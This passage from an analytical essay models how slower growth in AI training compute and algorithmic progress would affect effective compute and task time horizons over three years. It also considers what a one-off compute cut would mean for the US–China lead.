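If spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, the world's stock of compute would still grow about fivefold over the next three years, because old chips would keep working as new and better ones were added. That would be much slower than the growth of the largest training runs, which has been about fivefold a year.

The table shows the effect of training compute growing twofold a year for three years instead of fivefold. In the first row, algorithms improve threefold a year in both cases. In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, to 1.6-fold a year. The last column uses their estimate of ε.

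| Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Compute after 3 years | Effective compute after 3 years | Time horizon after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 125× | 3,375× | 40× |
| 2× | 3× | 8× | 216× | 11× |
| 2× | 1.6× | 8× | 33× | 5× |

A model that could do one-day tasks at the start would have successors that do 40-day tasks in the first case, 11-day tasks in the second and 5-day tasks in the third. If compute grew twofold a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, developers would need 4.5 years instead of three to reach the same 3,375-fold increase. If algorithmic progress slowed too, they would need seven years. Slower algorithmic progress would account for two and a half of the four years lost, so whether algorithms depend on compute matters more here than the slowdown in compute by itself.

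Faster algorithmic progress could cancel the slowdown. Algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year instead of threefold, a little less than twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. METR also estimates a doubling for Anthropic, but its estimate is for the overall improvement in Anthropic's models, with compute growing quickly.

A one-off cut would do much less damage than slower growth. If a developer gave up half of its compute but kept growing at the old rate, it would fall behind by about three months, or about five if its algorithms suffered in proportion. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* makes a similar argument about American limits on compute, since each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the one before. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't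 learn from American models. On those figures, American developers could give up half of their compute once and probably keep a small lead, but they would lose it before long if their compute grew at less than half their rivals' pace.
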